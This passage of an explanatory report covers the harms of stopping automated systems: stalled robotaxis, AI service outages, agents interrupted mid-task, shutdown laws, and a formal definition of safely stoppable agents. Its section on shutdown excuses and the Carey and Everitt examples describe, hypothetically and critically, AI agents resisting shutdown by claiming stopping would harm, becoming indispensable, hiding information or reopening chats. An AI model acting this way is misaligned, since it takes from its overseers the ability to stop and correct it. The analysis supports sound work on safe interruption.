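| Limiting how many cars can gather | One prank or jam involves fewer cars | Some genuine riders have to walk or wait |
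| Spotting clusters early | Staff can redirect other cars | No help to the first few cars |

Better software alone could get some stopped cars moving again sooner. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car to harass its passenger, Amina Green. She said the car was still stalled when they left, according to The Autopian's *Creeps Block A Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*.

Limiting how many cars can gather is especially effective on a dead-end street, where each car has to wait for the ones ahead of it. If 50 cars leave one at a time, 12 seconds apart, the last one gets out after ten minutes and the cars wait a total of 255 car-minutes. With a limit of ten cars, the last one gets out after two minutes and the total is 11 car-minutes, less than a twentieth as much.

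A sudden cluster of orders is also easy to spot. If a quiet street normally gets one order every ten minutes, the chance of getting ten or more in ten minutes is about one in nine million. Such a burst almost certainly has a common cause, though it could be a party rather than a prank. In either case, the software can send a few cars and ask everyone else to walk to the corner. Waymo's closure of two blocks until the morning was cruder. It lasted much longer than the jam and let 50 people deny the neighborhood a service overnight.

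### When the attacker picks the time and place

Most of these measures work without anyone knowing why a car stopped, which is useful because the motive is often hard to determine. A bus stuck behind a robotaxi is equally late whether the car misread a shadow or an activist put a cone on its hood, so a company that quickly moves its stopped cars out of the way limits the harm from both mistaken and malicious stops.

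Deliberate stops differ from accidental ones when an attacker chooses where they happen. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could stop cars in unusually dangerous places or block critical roads, such as those outside fire stations. Suppose a stop does 500 units of harm at 1% of locations and 5 units everywhere else. Accidental stops at random locations then do about 10 units of harm on average, while an attacker who knows the critical locations does 500 with every stop. Training the cars to pull over promptly might cut the harm at ordinary locations to 0.5 units but make no difference at critical ones, where there may be no free curb. The average harm from an accidental stop would fall by almost half, to about 5.5 units, but the harm from each of the attacker's stops would stay at 500. A company's record of ordinary stalls is therefore a poor guide to the harm an attacker could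 do.

Companies can treat critical locations differently because there are few of them. For example, they can route empty cars away from fire stations and answer requests for help from cars near those stations first.

Attackers can also stop many cars within a few minutes, which would overwhelm recovery crews much as a server failure does. A software update can permanently remove the cause of a false stop, but attackers whose method no longer works can look for another.

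The difference between a false stop and one triggered on purpose matters most for a passenger. Waiting in a locked car is usually safe after a false stop, but when somebody is smashing the windows, staying stopped keeps the passenger within the attacker's reach.

The threat of punishment may deter attackers, which it can't do for software faults. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over several attacks on Waymo cars in 2025, including one in which he allegedly dove onto a hood and put a cone on the sensors. The cars' cameras should make such cases easier to prove, but only if the police get the footage. Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack on him. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

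## Shutdown rules for AI models and agents

Stopping a robotaxi means stopping one car in one place, but a general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs as many copies at once, and other companies use its answers in their products. Stopping it can mean ending one task, cutting off one customer, withdrawing the model everywhere or halting the training of its successor. In each case, someone has to stop the software itself, because data centers cut off from the grid keep running on backup power, as those in Virginia did.

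If a model stops during a chat, the user gets no answer and can try again later. When a program calls the model, what happens after a stop depends on what the program's author planned. For example, if an online marketplace uses a model to screen sellers' photos and the model stops, the marketplace can hold back every photo, which prevents new listings, or publish them all unscreened. If the author didn't plan for a stop, either could happen.

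An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave some steps done and others not.

### OpenAI's outage of July 23, 2026

On July 23, 2026, from 7:44am to 2:26pm Pacific time, some users had trouble with ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the interface other software uses to call OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) traced the trouble to an infrastructure provider's maintenance system, which extended routine network work to more devices than intended and removed routes that traffic needed. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they rely on failed or timed out. Engineers began moving traffic out of the affected region after 65 minutes, and service first recovered at 11:16am.

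It then failed again when the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic, perhaps because the rush of returning requests looked like an attack. If so, recovering from the first stop caused a false alarm that triggered a second. Engineers had to get the protection lifted, and full recovery took another three hours. Programs that keep repeating failed requests can also make recovery harder. In another outage, OpenAI found that these retries temporarily increased traffic while successful conversation requests were down by about 35%.

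The July 23 outage also affected image moderation, so companies that relied on OpenAI for it faced the same choice as the marketplace. OpenAI did not publish how many people lost service or what the outage cost its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that the company had its fourth incident in four days two days later. It puts OpenAI's weekly users at 900 million, including 10 million who use agents.

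Customers can keep a second provider ready, but this helps less if both fail together. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called the overlap unusual. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing center that also affected its "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

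As with the sensors in a process plant, even a few shared failures matter. Two providers that are each down 1% of the time will both be down at once for about 53 minutes a year if their failures are independent, but for about nine and a half hours if a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause.

### An agent stopped between two databases

Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. It reads each record, deletes it from the old database and then writes it to the new one. If somebody stops the agent between the deletion and the write, the only copy of the record is in the agent's working memory, which disappears when its process ends. If each record takes one second and 0.2 seconds pass between the deletion and the write, a stop at a random moment has a 20% chance of destroying a record. If the agent works in batches of 500, one stop could destroy 500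 records.

The result depends on how the developer arranged the steps:

| Design | Where the record is if the agent stops between the two changes | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then write | Nowhere | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Save a checkpoint, delete, then write | In the checkpoint | Finish the write from the checkpoint |
| Mark as deleted, write, then erase a week later | Hidden in the old database | Remove the mark |
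| Write, check the copy, then delete | In both databases | Delete one copy |

A checkpoint is a saved record of what the agent has done and what it needs to continue. When an agent moves records between databases, the simplest way to avoid losing any is to write each one to the new database before deleting it from the old one. But stopping the agent between those steps leaves a duplicate, which can cause harm. If the records are subscriptions and both databases are used for billing, the customer is charged twice.

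Some database software can make the two changes as a unit. Each database prepares its change and locks the record, and then a coordinating program signals both to finish. This prevents losses and duplicates, but if the coordinating program stops before both databases receive the signal, the record can stay locked and unusable until the program restarts.

Other steps can't be reversed. If the agent has emailed customers that their accounts have moved, nobody can unsend the emails. The developer can only prepare a compensating action, a further step that makes up for an earlier one, such as sending a correction. Some customers will already have acted on the first email, so compensation is often partial.

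Whether to continue the agent's work or undo it depends on why the agent stopped. After a network outage, it should resume from its last checkpoint. If somebody stopped it because it was corrupting records, resuming would do more damage. Ordinary software, separate from the agent, should restore the old database instead, because an agent that has just corrupted records shouldn't be relied on to repair them.

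Stopping many agents at once can interrupt some of them at a harmful point, even if few agents are at that point at any moment. If 1% of 10 million users have an agent running, and one in 1,000 of those agents is between a deletion and a write, a complete shutdown would interrupt 100 agents between those two steps.

### How the laws are worded

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to developers of the largest AI models. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes this as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people ran from published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The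 developer would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this.

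| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The largest models | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |
| How fast the stop must be | "Promptly" | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Condition after the stop | Not specified | "A safe state", undefined | Not specified |
| Harm caused by stopping | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure | Covered only by "safe state" | Backup plans allowed but not required |

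Under SB 1047, a developer could have complied with a shutdown switch that cut off every customer mid-task, as long as it had first considered the effects on infrastructure. The developer would also have had trouble judging those effects. If a water company uses the model through software bought from a supplier, the developer may not know that the water company exists.

The duty in Article 14 applies to systems with a known use, so a provider can work out what a safe halt requires in that use. At a water plant, "safe state" could mean only that the AI does nothing harmful after it stops, or also that the water stays clean. The second reading makes far more sense. A technical standard could specify which meaning applies. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards to work from.

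The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 15, now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. They apply from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The general application date had been August 2, 2026.

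These articles do not require a general model's provider to keep a shutdown switch. Another part of the Act lets the European Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it sets no condition for the services that depend on the model. If that happened, a water company would have to rely on its own backup plan, which Article 15 leaves optional.

California's later law, SB 53, is weaker on shutdown than SB 1047. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that would require developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, but not to keep that ability. The law signed that September requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

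### Plans that can be aborted

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes switching an AI off from aborting its plan. In his example, an AI has to paint a car pink and builds tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines keep going. In an abortable plan, the AI builds the machines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves. The half-finished job and the abort together should then have very little effect on the world.

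The same distinction applies to the database agent, with less at stake. Killing its process is a shutdown, while restoring the old database is an abort. Both kinds of abort work only if they reach everything the plan has set in motion. If one self-copying machine doesn't receive the instruction, it can start the process again, so a plan that avoids such machines is safer than one with a very good abort mechanism.

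### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proposes a formal definition of an agent that people can safely stop. Let U measure how well things go for the human, with 0 as neutral, and let U<sub>stop</sub> be the value of U if the agent shuts down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- **Obedience:** if the human requests a shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
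- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever the information the human has implies that E[U] < E[U<sub>stop</sub>], where E is the expected value.
- **Caution:** E[U<sub>stop</sub>] ≥ 0, so shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average.

For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking would fail the first condition if it opened a new window when the user ended the chat. It would fail the second if it hid information that would have made the user want to stop.

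Together the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, the human asks the agent to stop and it obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>stop</sub>] ≥ 0.

Without caution, the guarantee fails even if the off switch works perfectly. Suppose an AI runs a town's water treatment, and the water company has dismissed everyone who could run the plant by hand. The AI starts making mistakes that do 10 units of harm, but stopping it would leave the town without clean water, which would do 50. A vigilant manager therefore lets it continue, and the town is worse off by 10 even though the AI would have obeyed a request to stop. If the company had kept a crew that could take over without harming the town, the manager would have stopped the AI and avoided the harm.

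Caution is judged on average, so an agent can count as cautious even if stopping it at the wrong moment would be very harmful. Suppose a stop leaves the human 1 unit better off than neutral at 99% of moments and 50 units worse off at the other 1%. The average is 0.49 units better than neutral, so the agent passes. Carey and Everitt note that each moment can be treated as a separate shutdown problem. An agent that deletes records before rewriting them would then fail the test between the deletion and the rewrite.

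The definition is also hard to apply, because caution and vigilance depend on what the human values, and a designer never knows that completely. Carey and Everitt suggest training methods that favor small or reversible effects, which require the designer to know less about those values. They also warn that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and say that a proper shutdown should return control to the user responsibly.

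### "Stopping would do harm" as an excuse

Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous system running can claim that stopping it would be worse. The owner may have a lot of money at stake. An AI agent pursuing a goal may also have a reason to resist, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. The agent could even make the claim true by becoming so indispensable that a vigilant human never asks it to stop. Carey and Everitt included caution in their definition to close this loophole.

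SB 1047's wording could have given developers an excuse to delay a shutdown. A developer facing an urgent demand to shut down could have pointed to critical infrastructure and asked for more time, and outsiders would have found it hard to check whether the concern was genuine.

The best response to the risk of harmful stops is for designers to make interruption safe in advance, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. Under the formal definition, an obedient agent must shut down when told to, even if stopping causes harm. It can still report that it is halfway through moving a record, as long as the human decides whether to stop it.

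Rehearsing a shutdown makes it much easier to test an owner's claim that stopping the system would do too much harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is malfunctioning in a way that would do 1,000 units of harm. By the rule from section one, it should be stopped if stopping it would do less than 100 units. The owner says stopping it would do 200. If a drill last month did 20, the owner has to explain what has changed. If the drill did 200, the owner has known about the problem for a month and should have been fixing it.

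Unplanned outages provide similar evidence. OpenAI's service was impaired for nearly seven hours on July 23, so a customer who could not survive a seven-hour shutdown was already taking a serious risk. That outage was only partial, though, and an ordered shutdown could last for weeks. But a company can rehearse a shutdown in one region or with a few customers at a time. OpenAI is expanding its tests of how it recovers when a region fails, and the same tests could show how deliberately cutting off a region would affect customers.

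Drills have to be repeated because a model might have ten dependent services at launch and 1,000 two years later, when the people who used to do the work by hand may have left. The conditions for stopping a model should also be written down before anyone has a reason to bend them. According to Pillsbury, SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety protocol to describe when the developer would enact a full shutdown.

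A safe stop can still be too slow. Suppose an orderly shutdown takes a minute and does 5 units of harm, while cutting the system off immediately does 50. If the system has a probability p of doing 1,000 units of harm during that minute, waiting is better only if

5 + 1,000p < 50,

or p < 4.5%. Operators therefore need both kinds of stop, and the orderly one needs a deadline that the AI cannot extend. Otherwise, an agent that is trying to avoid shutdown could always find one more record to move.

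For some tasks, no amount of preparation makes a stop harmless. A surgical robot can't pause indefinitely in the middle of an operation, so a surgeon has to be ready to take over. If no person or independent system could take over a task, stopping the AI would be harmful, which is a good reason not to give it the task.

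## How fallback states limit the damage: the cases compared

The harm from stopping an AI system depends mainly on its fallback state, how many units stop together and how quickly someone can clear them. The table compares the main cases on these points.

| Case | Trigger | What the fallback depended on | Stopped at once | Who could clear it | Time to clear | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
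| Cruise outage, June 2022 | Lost server | A link to remote staff | Nearly 60 cars within 90 minutes | Remote staff or a crew | About two hours at one corner | Blocked streets; no known injuries |
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | Impact with a pedestrian | Knowing where she was | One car | Rescuers at the scene | Unknown | Pedestrian dragged about 20 feet |
| Waymo blackout, December 2025 | Dark traffic signals | Quick answers from remote staff | Unknown; at most 829 cars | Remote staff or a crew | Unknown; at least two minutes per event | An ambulance 40 minutes late |
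| Waymo in Austin, March 2026 | Unknown | Remote advice | One car, then four or five | Remote staff | From about a minute to several minutes | Ambulances delayed; no effect on patient care, according to the city |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | Unknown; probably lost servers | Unknown; probably a link to the servers | At least 100 cars | Company staff | 30 minutes or more for some cars | Reported collisions; no injuries, according to police |
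| Torrance refinery, February 2015 | Turbine vibration | A worn valve and steam pressure | One unit | Plant operators | Exploded after 44 hours | Four minor injuries; over a year of limited output |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | High voltage | Voltage control elsewhere on the grid | 2,010 MW in 21 seconds, then the whole grid | Grid operators | Up to 16 hours | Over 50 million people without power |
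| Virginia data centers, July 2026 | Voltage dips | Batteries and generators on site | About 3,800 MW | Data center staff and controls | Half an hour | Higher grid voltage; no reported blackout |
| Boston Scientific pacemakers | Battery voltage dips | Fixed settings that don't suit every patient | One at a time | Surgeons | Unknown; lasts until surgery | Four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Faulty software | Paper procedures | 759 hospitals with a detected disruption | IT staff, by hand | Under six hours for 58% of services | Delayed procedures; effect on patients unknown |
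| China's market halts, January 2016 | Falls of 5% and 7% | Investors' trust in the reopening | The whole share market | The exchange, on a schedule | 15 minutes, then the next session | Further selling; the halts' share of it unknown |
| OpenAI outage, July 2026 | Network maintenance | Each customer's own plans | Unknown | Engineers | Nearly seven hours | Unknown |

The number of units that stop is a poor guide to the harm. A single Cruise car badly hurt someone, while 3,800 MW of data centers disconnected from the grid and their computers kept running. The data centers had on-site backup power that did not depend on the grid. Cruise's stalled cars needed the connection they had just lost, and Waymo's needed staff who were already overwhelmed by the same blackout.

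These cases are well known because something went wrong, so the table is better evidence of how fallbacks fail than of how often they fail. Waymo's cars, for example, also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

### Where a faulty car should go

A car that can't continue normally has four main options. The table lists them from the most disruptive for other traffic to the least.

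| Fallback state | Sensors it needs | Power and controls it needs | Connection it needs | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | None for a blind stop; forward sensing to follow the lane | Brakes, and steering on a bend | None to stop, but usually one to get help | Blocked traffic, or a rear-end crash on a fast road |
| Stop at the roadside | Front, side and rear | Brakes, steering and power for perhaps a minute | None | Blocking a bus stop or fire station |
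| Leave the junction or expressway, then pull over | Front, side and rear, plus a reliable position | The same for several minutes | None, if the map is on board | Driving a kilometer or more with a fault |
| Finish the trip at reduced speed | Nearly everything, perhaps at shorter range | Nearly everything | None to drive, though local rules may require one | The longest exposure to the fault |

Fallbacks that disturb traffic less require more of the car to be working. For most faults, the best choice is to leave the junction or expressway and then pull over. Finishing the trip saves the passenger some trouble but adds little for anyone else, so it suits only minor faults, such as losing one of several overlapping sensors. Right after a collision, the car should stay where it is until somebody has checked around and under it.

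Driving to an exit can be safer than stopping in the lane, even for a car with a fairly bad fault. In the Wuhan illustration, a car that stood in an expressway lane for 30 minutes had about a 5% chance of causing a crash. If the exit is two kilometers away, driving there is safer unless the fault creates more than about a 2.5% chance of a crash per kilometer. The risk might be that high for a car that can't see ahead, but it isn't for a car that has only lost contact with its server.

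Designers have been matching fallbacks to faults for years. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) based the choice of fallback on the state of the vehicle and its environment. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of stopped states, so that a car with a worse fault has a simpler one to fall back on. The simplest has to work even if the driving system has stopped working. Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, notes that SAE's J3016 covers what a partly disabled driving system does but not what the vehicle does after the system fails completely. Designers and regulators still have to deal with that case, in which the car may have little more than its brakes.

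### What the UN and ISO rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver remains available. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds, then begins a "minimum risk maneuver" that brings it to a stop. A severe fault can start the maneuver immediately.

The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the shoulder or its own lane. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h, up to 130 km/h, only if it can change lanes while coming to a stop. Changing lanes requires working sensors at the front, sides and rear, so a car that loses its rear sensors at 130 km/h may have to stop in its lane. At the normal braking limit of 4 meters per second squared, stopping takes nine seconds and 163 meters, which gives drivers behind some warning.

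Regulation 157 does not allow the car to move off after the maneuver without manual input. Even if the regulation had covered the Cruise car in San Francisco, this rule might not have prevented the second movement, which dragged the pedestrian. The car's first stop was emergency braking, and the regulation allows a car to drive off by itself after that. A separate clause requires the car to respond properly to a collision, such as by stopping, if a careful human driver would have noticed the collision.

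Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. Experts were still amending it in September 2026, according to UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the work.

Newer rules cover cars with no driver to fall back on. In June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They come in two versions, and neither is yet binding on manufacturers:

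- **UN Regulation 185** is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027.
- **Global Technical Regulation 26** is for a separate group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing some or all of it into its own rules, and must give the UN a reason if it decides it can't.

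AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that, under the new rules, a car that can't continue and has nobody to take over must reach a "mitigated risk condition". According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The draft regulation also had a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which suggests that its drafters saw blocked roads as a problem in their own right.

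The rules are weakest on where the car should stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a working paper on incident reports, points out that a manufacturer need not report a car that reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location. A company therefore might not have to report a stoppage like the one in Wuhan. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that every car leaving the conditions it was designed for should aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

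UN experts have left much of this to a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes their working papers. In September 2026, Canada proposed listing a lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions. Britain suggested the group might develop requirements for how a car performs when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened in the December blackout. The new group first meets on December 7, 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029. A guidance document could come sooner, since UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records a possible vote in March 2027.

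China has moved faster. Its mandatory standard requires Level 3 cars to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver, and applies to all models from July 1, 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The June draft had proposed a date one month later for models that already had approval.

ISO published the first part of ISO 23793, its standard on these maneuvers, in July 2024 (ISO, 2024). It classifies the maneuvers and sets requirements for the two simplest ones. In a straight stop the car only brakes, and in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay in its lane. A second part, which ISO registered as a project in August 2024, covers stops on the shoulder. The first part leaves out how a car detects a failure and decides to start the maneuver, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore carry out an in-lane stop correctly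 even when it had no good reason to stop.

These documents mostly concern one vehicle at a time, but a hundred cars that each stop correctly under Regulation 157 could together block an expressway.

### What different systems need from a fallback

Cars and grid equipment mostly need to avoid simultaneous stops. A city can absorb one stalled car, and a grid can absorb one disconnected solar plant. Problems arise when many units respond to the same disturbance in the same way, as the inverters did during the Blue Cut fire. Owners can reduce this risk by giving units different settings or delays, but each setting must still protect the equipment.

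For a patient who depends on a pacemaker, a single stop is an emergency, so spreading stops over time doesn't help. The fallback has to pace the heart well enough for the patients who need it most, and Safety Mode did not always do that.

A process plant needs a managed transition. Operators have to know which valves hold back the material left inside, how long those valves will hold and what to do if one leaks. A standby mode like Torrance's Safe Park should have a time limit, after which staff must restart or shut down completely.

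In markets, stopping all trading at once can be better than stopping it in stages, because sellers move to whatever is still trading. Above all, investors need to believe they will soon be able to trade again at a fair price. China's 7% rule, which closed the market for the day, gave them little reason to believe this.

### One hundred cars and ten crews

The harm from a simultaneous stop is easiest to see in how long it takes to clear the cars. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each takes 30 minutes to reach and move a car. If 100 cars stop at widely separated times, a crew is always free, so each car blocks the road for half an hour, for a total of 50 car-hours.

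If all 100 stop at once, the crews clear ten cars every half hour. The first ten wait half an hour and the last ten wait five hours. For n cars, c crews and a time D per car, the average wait is

D(n/c + 1)/2,

or 2.75 hours here, for a total of 275 car-hours. With 200 cars the average would be 5.25 hours and the total 1,050 car-hours. Doubling the number of cars therefore makes the total almost four times as large.

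The real result would probably be worse, because crews have to drive through the jam. But they can limit the harm by choosing which cars to clear first. If ten of the cars are blocking hospitals or fire stations, starting with those cuts the wait there to half an hour without adding crews.

The next table applies four kinds of measure to the same 100 cars. The staffing figures assume one person per crew and about 4.2 employees to cover each position around the clock.

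| Measure | Average wait | Total blockage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.75 hours | 275 car-hours | None in advance |
| Stop ten cars every half hour | 0.5 hours | 50 car-hours | 225 car-hours of driving with a suspected fault |
| Let 90 cars clear the road by themselves | 0.5 hours for the other ten | 5 car-hours | Backup equipment and testing for every car |
| Double the crews to 20 | 1.5 hours | 150 car-hours | About 42 more employees |
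| Have 100 crews | 0.5 hours | 50 car-hours | About 380 more employees |
| Use drills to cut recovery to 20 minutes | 1.8 hours | 183 car-hours | Staff time, and some cars out of service |

**Staggered stops** replace 225 car-hours of standing in the road with 225 car-hours of driving. That is an improvement if the cars are still safe to drive, but such cars could usually go straight to a depot. Staggering is more useful before anything has failed. If a company sends an update to five cars first and it stops them, the crews can clear all five within half an hour. The drawback is that safety and security fixes reach the rest of the fleet later.

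**A fallback independent of the failed part** has by far the largest effect, cutting the blockage by 98%, compared with 45% for doubling the crews. Even with a 10% chance that the backup shares the fault and fails completely, the expected blockage is 32 car-hours. Companies must pay for this equipment on every car and keep testing it, since it may sit unused for months. If the cars lose only the server, however, they already have the equipment they need to drive away, and most of the cost is in writing and testing the software.

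If a company hired enough recovery staff for its worst hour, they would be idle nearly all the time. It could instead pay tow operators to be on call, or share crews with a competitor. Sharing works well when one company's servers fail but badly in a blackout or flood, when both companies need the crews. Staffing for the worst hour makes more sense for remote assistants, who can help from other cities without traveling, as long as those cities aren't having the same emergency.

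Drills take little labor by comparison. Ten crews that practice for four hours use 40 hours of labor. They might learn that half of the 30 minutes per car is spent finding it or getting permission to move it. A drill could also show that each car actually takes 45 minutes, in which case the last car would wait seven and a half hours. To avoid blocking roads, most of the drill should take place in a depot, with a few cars on quiet streets at night. Refineries can rehearse on simulators, and pacemaker manufacturers have to test on the bench because they can't switch a patient's device into its backup mode for practice.

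Most robotaxi companies should make their cars able to clear the road without help, release updates in stages and run drills before deciding how many crews to add. An independent fallback cannot move a car with a broken axle or a flat battery, so companies still need some crews.

### When to stop everything at once

A company should stop every unit immediately and accept the jam mainly when all the units share a fault that makes continuing very dangerous. Suppose a serious crash is as bad as 1,000 hours of a car blocking a lane. Staggering the stops of the 100 cars is then better only if the fault causes less than one serious crash per 1,000 hours of driving. A bad update that keeps the software from detecting pedestrians could easily exceed that rate in a busy city. The company should stop those cars immediately, even if the last one waits five hours for a crew.

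The company should still use the best fallback it can trust. If the software can't see pedestrians, driving to the curb may be as dangerous as continuing, so the cars should brake where they are. If only the brakes are faulty, coasting to the roadside may be safer. If an attacker has taken control of the steering, the company can't rely on any maneuver that requires steering.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If a company discovers that a shared flaw is making its agents corrupt customers' records, it should stop all of them, even though a few will be halfway through a change. The others will do more damage every minute they keep running. If pacemakers share a fault, stopping them immediately is never right, so doctors have to monitor the patients who depend on pacing and replace their devices in order of risk.

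An operator who waits to find out whether a fault is shared across the fleet may lose the chance to stop in time. One car that drives past a pedestrian without slowing could have a dirty sensor, but three doing so within ten minutes of an update suggest that the update is at fault. Companies should decide in advance how many such reports trigger a full stop and who can order it overnight. They should also be prepared for some of those stops to prove unnecessary.
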